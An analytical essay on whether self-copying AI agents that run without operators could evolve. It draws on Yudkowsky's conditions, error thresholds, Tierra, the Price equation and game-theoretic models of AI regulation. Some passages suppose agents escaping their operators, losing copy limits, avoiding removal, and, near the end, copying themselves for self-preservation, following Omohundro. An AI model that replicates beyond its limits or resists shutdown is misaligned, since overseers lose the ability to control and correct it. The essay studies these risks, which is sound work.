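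In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described how exact copying could keep self-copying machines from evolving. His example was microscopic robots that build more robots like themselves. Their makers could encrypt the building instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble the whole text. Every working robot would then have the same instructions, so no version could spread at another's expense.

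Some errors could still pass from robot to robot outside the instructions. Yudkowsky imagined a fault in a robot's arm that makes the robot build the same fault into its offspring. The fault saves one atom, so a robot with it copies itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000. He thought selection would achieve very little with differences that small.

An AI agent's notes are outside its weights in the same way, but they can matter much more. The odd-job agent earns $60 a day, costs $48 a day to run and needs $120 to set up a copy. If one agent finds a server that costs only $24 a day and records it in its notes, it will save $36 a day instead of $12 and can pay for a copy every three or four days instead of every ten. Its copies will start with the same note.

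### Where heritable differences could come from

Notes and memories are probably the easiest source of variation among copies. Two identical agents start to accumulate different ones as soon as they work for different customers. Most of these won't affect how long an agent lasts, but some will.

An agent could also edit its own instructions or code. The Darwin Gödel Machine already does this, though people chose the tests used to evaluate its edits. A small edit to written instructions usually has a small effect, while one wrong character in a program can stop it from running.

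Fine-tuning changes the weights. It requires training data and more computing than most notes or edits do, so an agent with little money might be unable to afford it.

People can also merge two models by combining their weights, which Laufer and colleagues compare to sexual reproduction. They found that merging is much rarer on Hugging Face than other ways of making a new model, but they expect it to become more popular.

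Many agents have no weights of their own because they call a commercial model over the internet. When the developer updates that model, every agent that uses it changes on the same day. This can greatly change the whole lineage without creating differences among its members.

So an unattended lineage would have ways to vary. It is less clear whether the differences would last long enough, and matter enough, for anything complicated to develop.

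### What it takes to build something complicated

Yudkowsky argued that competition between things that copy themselves is not enough to produce complex adaptations. He listed seven conditions, which in simpler terms are:

1. The things copy themselves.
2. They differ substantially from one another.
3. They differ substantially in how many copies they leave.
4. The same traits keep being linked to leaving more copies.
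5. Descendants resemble even their distant ancestors closely.
6. New individuals often replace a large part of the population.
7. All of this continues for many generations.

In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith treated conditions like these as matters of degree. He placed evolving populations in a "Darwinian space", with typical cases of natural selection in one region and marginal cases elsewhere. Boudry and Friederich list four of its dimensions: how accurate copying is, how much success depends on an individual's own traits, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and whether only specialised parts of the body reproduce.

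Unattended agents could copy files very accurately. Their fitness would change fairly smoothly with changes to their written instructions but abruptly with changes to their code. They would have no equivalent of eggs and sperm, so anything an agent writes in its notes could pass to its copies, whereas a change in an animal's skin cells dies with the animal.

**Poor inheritance.** Yudkowsky used his conditions to explain why companies don't evolve much, although they compete, go bankrupt and sometimes start new companies. A company's character depends heavily on its senior managers, who can't also be in the new company. If a company hardly resembles its great-great-grandparent, selection can't build on anything that happened more than four generations ago. A variant that leaves 5% more copies than its rivals gains only about 22% on them in four generations.

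The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in 1971 how accurate copying has to be. Suppose the best version of a text leaves σ times as many copies as altered versions do. The text has L parts, and each part has a probability μ of changing whenever something copies the text. If we ignore changes that happen to restore the original, the best version lasts only if

σ × (1 − μ)<sup>L</sup> > 1

Once the rate of copying errors passes a limit called the error threshold, altered versions appear faster than selection can remove them. The best version then disappears, even though no other version is better.

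Suppose an agent's instructions contain 200 sentences, and agents with the original instructions leave twice as many copies as agents with altered ones. The original can survive an error rate of up to about 0.35% per sentence. If each agent retells its instructions to its copies from memory and changes the meaning of 1% of the sentences, the left side of the formula is about 0.27, and the original will be lost.

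The error threshold isn't a problem for an agent that copies its instructions as a file, because the sentences it doesn't edit stay the same. It is a more serious obstacle for things copied by summary or imitation, such as the personas that users revive in other companies' models.

Most helpful changes are lost by chance before they can spread. By Yudkowsky's figures, a new mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, because the few individuals that have it at first may die for unrelated reasons. Chance matters even more when success has little to do with traits. Hype influenced the survival of the Spore.fun agents more than their original design did, so their descendants had little chance to inherit whatever made an agent successful.

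Unattended copies may go through too few generations for selection to spread a new trait. Yudkowsky wrote that a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread. A lineage that starts from one agent and doubles every generation would fill ten million machines in its 24th generation. After that, new copies can run only where old ones have stopped. Yudkowsky thought self-copying robots might consume the whole Earth and then hardly change before the Sun died, because almost none of them would need replacing.

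AI agents would probably stop running more often than that, since they can run out of money or lose their servers. People would also delete them. These losses shrink a lineage but make room for new variants.

In the meantime, the agents would keep much of what people had selected for. A reader of Boudry's essay on the evolution of AI pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because humans bred their ancestors. An escaped AI system might likewise stay fairly docile for a long time, especially if its weights never changed. But if it was good at breaking into computers when it escaped, it would keep that ability too.

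When agents borrow traits from one another, the traits can spread quickly while selection between lineages weakens. Suppose one agent finds a more efficient way to work, and every other agent copies the method within a day. The agent that found it has no advantage left, so its lineage won't grow faster than the others.

Redesign in large steps also leaves less for selection to contribute. Yudkowsky measured that contribution in bits, where one bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question. Selection that keeps one agent in a thousand supplies about ten bits. A page of computer code can take thousands of bits to specify. If a language model writes the page and selection only determines whether it is kept, nearly all of the design comes from the model.

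So an unattended lineage can change more than selection alone could change it. An agent that rewrites itself with the help of a capable language model could acquire a complicated new ability in one generation. But selection wouldn't have built that ability, so we can't predict its purpose from what helps agents spread. It is more likely to reflect what the agent was trying to do when it rewrote itself.

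Selection can also matter without building anything complicated. A reader replied to Yudkowsky with the example of robots that copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. If a mutation breaks that circuit in one robot, the robot's descendants can multiply without limit. Similarly, an AI agent could lose the instruction "make no more than three copies" through a single careless edit. Agents without the limit would soon outnumber the rest after one step of selection, without gaining any new ability.

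### Parasites in Tierra

Tierra is the best-known example of blind selection among programs, and Müller and colleagues use it as part of their evidence. The biologist Tom Ray developed it in 1990 and described it in a 1991 paper. It is a simulated computer whose memory holds many small programs that copy themselves. Tierra frees memory for new programs by deleting the oldest ones and those that make the most errors.

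A program in Tierra finds the next piece of code to run by searching the memory for the nearest matching pattern, which may be in a neighbour's code. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that some programs unexpectedly evolved into parasites, which ran their neighbours' code and so could do without some of their own. Hyper-parasites then evolved that took processor time from the parasites.

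Nobody had selected for parasitism, so its appearance in Tierra is good evidence that unattended copying can build new traits, including ones that serve nobody outside the population. But Ray's design provided much of what selection needed. *Tierra's missing neutrality* describes the system's three kinds of random mutation, including changes at random places in memory and copying mistakes. The system also deleted programs, which ensured that new ones kept replacing old ones.

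Earlier experiments did less well. *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* describes a simulated world set up by the researcher Rasmussen, in which programs that tried to copy themselves overwrote the programs next to them. The populations died out very quickly. Ray avoided this problem by designing a world in which self-copying programs could survive their own mistakes and those of their neighbours.

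Unlike Tierra, the internet wasn't designed to help self-copying agents evolve. An agent that makes a bad change to its own code may stop working, and it may lose its server if it misses a payment. But a language model can repair broken code, which random mutation almost never does. Tierra shows that selection among unattended copies can build new traits, but because of these differences, we can't use it to estimate how soon AI agents would produce something similar.

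The simulation in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) is closer to the odd-job agents. Its servers distribute free videos, pay their own rent and set up more servers when they can afford it. Each server inherits a level of caution from its parent, with small random changes. A more cautious server keeps more money in reserve before it makes a copy.

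Dogariu and Pouwelse had expected cautious lineages to survive better when income stopped. They didn't, and selection favoured less cautious servers because they reproduced faster when income was high. Unattended copying can therefore change a population in ways its designers didn't expect. But selection could only adjust the level of caution, a trait the designers had built in, and couldn't produce new traits.

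### When selection turns against useful copies

To work out whether unattended copying makes a population less useful, we need to know how many copies useful and useless agents leave when people are choosing and when nobody is. We also need to allow for copies that differ from their parents, which the simple version of the Price equation leaves out. The full version is

change in ū = Cov(w, u)/w̄ + E(wΔu)/w̄

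The symbols mean the following:

- u is how useful an agent is. In the examples here it is 1 for a useful agent and 0 for a useless one.
- ū is the average of u over all agents, which here is the share of agents that are useful.
- w is an agent's fitness.
- w̄ is the average of w over all agents.
- Cov(w, u) is the covariance of fitness and usefulness.
- Δu is the average usefulness of the copies an agent contributes, minus the agent's own usefulness.
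- E(wΔu) is the average of w times Δu over all agents, so changes count for more in agents that leave many copies.

Suppose for now that copies are exactly as useful as their parents, so that Δu is zero. The table gives invented figures for the number of copies an agent contributes per period.

| | Useful agent | Useless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attended | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Unattended | 1 | 2 |

Operators order more of the useful agents and switch off most of the useless ones. When nobody chooses, the useless agents do better because they spend all their time and money making copies, while the useful ones spend some of it on their customers.

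If chance decides which agents go unattended in each period, the outcome depends on the share that do. With 20% unattended, useful agents leave 1.4 copies on average and useless ones leave 0.8, so a population that starts half useful becomes about 64% useful in one period. With 80% unattended, useful agents leave 1.1 copies and useless ones leave 1.7, so the same starting population becomes about 39% useful.

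The two kinds of agent leave equal numbers of copies when exactly half of the population is unattended. Above that share, the covariance is negative and selection favours useless agents. On these figures, the population would still become more useful over time even if people left a large minority of copies unattended.

Chance is unlikely to decide anew each period which agents are unattended, because a copy that escapes its operator will usually make copies that have no operator either. Suppose there are a million useful agents whose lineages stay attended and one useless agent whose lineage stays unattended. If the useful agents multiply by 1.5 each period and the useless lineage by 2, the useless lineage grows by a third relative to the useful agents each period. It overtakes them in period 49, despite starting as a single agent.

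There would be about 563 trillion useless agents by period 49, but computing capacity would run out long before then. If there is room for 100 million agents, the useful ones alone would fill it in period 12, when the useless lineage would have only 4,096 members. If the shortage then reduces both groups by the same percentage, the useless lineage still overtakes the useful one in period 49. If operators instead keep the machines they pay for, the useless lineage can grow only on whatever machines are left.

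People can also remove unattended agents. If they remove 60% of the useless lineage in each period, it shrinks by 20% per period instead of doubling, and dies out. Removing more than half would be enough, as long as the agents don't become harder to find.

Whether a shrinking lineage produces a variant that searchers can't find depends on how often copies differ from the original. A lineage of 1,000 agents that shrinks to 80% of its size each period will make about 5,000 new copies before it disappears. If one new copy in 100,000 is such a variant, the chance that at least one appears is about 5%. The chance is over 99% if the rate is one in 1,000, and zero if every copy is exact.

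### When copies differ from their parents

Changes between parents and copies can strengthen selection or cancel it out. Suppose all the agents in the table are unattended, and half are useful. Selection alone would reduce the useful share from 50% to 33% in one period. Now suppose each agent uses a language model to revise its copies' instructions. The model's developer trained it to be helpful, so its revisions turn half of the useless agents' copies into useful ones.

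The covariance part of the equation is still negative, at −17 percentage points, but the other part is +33 points. The useful share therefore rises to 67%, even though useless agents leave twice as many copies as useful ones. The revisions could also lower the useful share if they tended to remove whatever slowed copying.

Dogariu and Pouwelse's simulation has a small effect of this kind. They programmed each server's caution to move a fifth of the way back towards a middle value of 0.5, so a parent with a caution of 0.40 has children that average 0.42. Selection for less cautious servers therefore has to overcome a pull in the other direction in every generation.

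Model families on Hugging Face pass on traits much less reliably than DNA does. Laufer and colleagues compared about 320,000 parent and child models and found that 15% of children had a different licence from their parent. At that rate, if no lineage ever changed back, only about 44% of lineages would still have the original licence after five generations. A model's listed task, such as translation or image recognition, changed even more often, in 23% of cases.

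The shift towards more open licences was also fairly consistent. Laufer and colleagues found an order for the twenty most common licences that 84% of the changes between them followed. Some changes apparently breached the original licence's terms. On average, a parent model's documentation was about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derived models had documentation labelled as automatically generated.

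Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressures and developers' habits explain these trends. But a difference between parent and child belongs in the Δu term of the Price equation, not in the covariance term, which measures selection. To find out whether selection favours open licences, we would need to know whether models with open licences have more children than other models. If every developer who fine-tunes a model switches to a more open licence, open licences will spread even if they make no difference to how many children a model has.

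These data are also about labels, and people decided to make nearly all of these models. Still, the data suggest that the population of AI models can change quickly in one direction without selection causing much of the change. Unattended agents that rewrite themselves might also change mainly through the rewriting.

### Cowen's request for a model

In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Hendrycks for a formal model of the argument he had published in 2023. Cowen didn't understand how Hendrycks could put the probability of doom above 80% based on verbal arguments.

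Cowen thought that people, at least in the early days, will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them. He also thought people can set terms for an AI system, as an employer does for an employee, so that the system does better when it delivers better results. Economists call these principal–agent contracts. Cowen thought people could get a fair amount of work out of AI systems this way even if the systems sometimes shirked. People might stop investing in them if the systems shirked altogether.

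The attended row of the table includes both of Cowen's points in a simple form. Operators copy the agents they like, and an agent that doesn't deliver gets fewer copies. If most lineages stay attended, he is right that selection will tend to favor agents that please people, though some may do so by flattery. Among unattended agents, the contracts stop working for the same reason that this selection does. Nobody can threaten to stop paying an agent that runs on a stolen machine or on its own savings.

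The example's result depends on invented figures, so it can't settle the disagreement between Cowen and Hendrycks. If useless agents left 0.9 copies each when unattended, instead of 2, selection would favour useful ones however many were unattended. To settle the disagreement, they would have to measure how many agents are unattended, whether their copies stay unattended, and which kinds spread fastest when nobody is choosing. Hendrycks argues mainly about competition among operators. That competition could change the attended row too, if operators came to prefer agents that are profitable for them and harmful to others.

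A group of researchers around the computer scientist The Anh Han has published more detailed models. In Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, users decide whether to trust an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. People in each group tend to copy others in the group who are doing better. A developer does better by making a safe system if

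fine × share of users who trust × share of regulators who enforce > extra cost of safety

If the fine is 10, the extra cost of safety is 4 and 80% of users trust the system, then more than half of the regulators have to enforce the rules.

In the basic version, regulators won't enforce the rules. They receive funding whenever users adopt an AI system, whether or not they enforce anything, and enforcement costs money, so a regulator that does nothing always does better than one that enforces the rules. As enforcement disappears, even an enormous fine stops having any effect.

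Alalawi and colleagues found two remedies. A government can reward regulators for catching unsafe developers, which works to some extent if the AI system isn't too risky for users. Or users can refuse to adopt systems when the regulator has a bad reputation, so a regulator that does nothing loses its funding. This works if enforcement isn't too expensive.

A later paper, *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), models users who deal with the same developer repeatedly. Checking on the developer has a cost, and users who trust it check less often. The model has three stable outcomes: users avoid AI systems while developers make unsafe ones, users widely adopt unsafe systems, or users widely adopt safe ones. The safe outcome is stable if the penalty for unsafe systems is greater than the extra cost of safety.

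Even a small penalty can deter unsafe developers if users check on them. In one simulation, a developer earns 4 per round from a user, safety costs 0.5 and the penalty for being unsafe is only 0.1. If the user never checks, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round and a safe one earns 3.5. If the user checks and leaves the unsafe developer after the first round, that developer averages 0.39 per round over ten rounds, while the safe one still earns 3.5.

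In this simulation, all developers soon made safe systems when checking was easy. When checking was harder, periods of safety alternated with periods in which users stopped checking and developers took advantage. When it was very hard, users first trusted AI without checking and then stopped using it. This supports the idea that selection by users works only while they can easily find out what they are getting.

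These models answer part of Cowen's request, because people in them choose AI systems and influence what developers make. But only the behaviour of users, developers and regulators evolves. The AI systems don't copy themselves, and a system always loses its income from a user who stops adopting it, so the models cover only attended copying. A model of both attended and unattended copying would need a user who can refuse a system and a system that can continue even when refused.

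### Self-preservation without selection

All of these arguments assume that self-preservation would develop only if selection favoured it. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system could acquire it just by planning. In a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, he wrote that AI systems would have a strong drive to preserve themselves "unless they are explicitly constructed otherwise". His reasoning is the same as in Russell's coffee example.

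Suppose a historian tells an agent to keep an archive of letters online for ten years, gives it some money and dies a month later. The agent works out that the archive will disappear if its server fails, so it rents another server and starts a second copy of itself there. It has no ancestors that competed to survive, and there is no population of agents for selection to act on. The ability to make a copy is the only one of Yudkowsky's conditions that has to hold. The agent may still be useful to people who read the letters, but it would behave the same way if nobody ever visited the archive.

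The argument depends heavily on assumptions about the system. An agent that answers only one question at a time has no reason to plan for next year. The historian could also have told the agent to stop if nobody renewed its instructions, and developers can train agents to accept being switched off. Omohundro's wording allows for this.

But a system that reasoned in this way wouldn't need many generations to become hard to remove, so few generations and poor inheritance would be no protection against it. If it started to copy itself, selection would only have to keep a trait that was already there. Exact copying prevents a lineage from evolving new ways to survive, but it would pass on the goal and the ability to plan for it unchanged.
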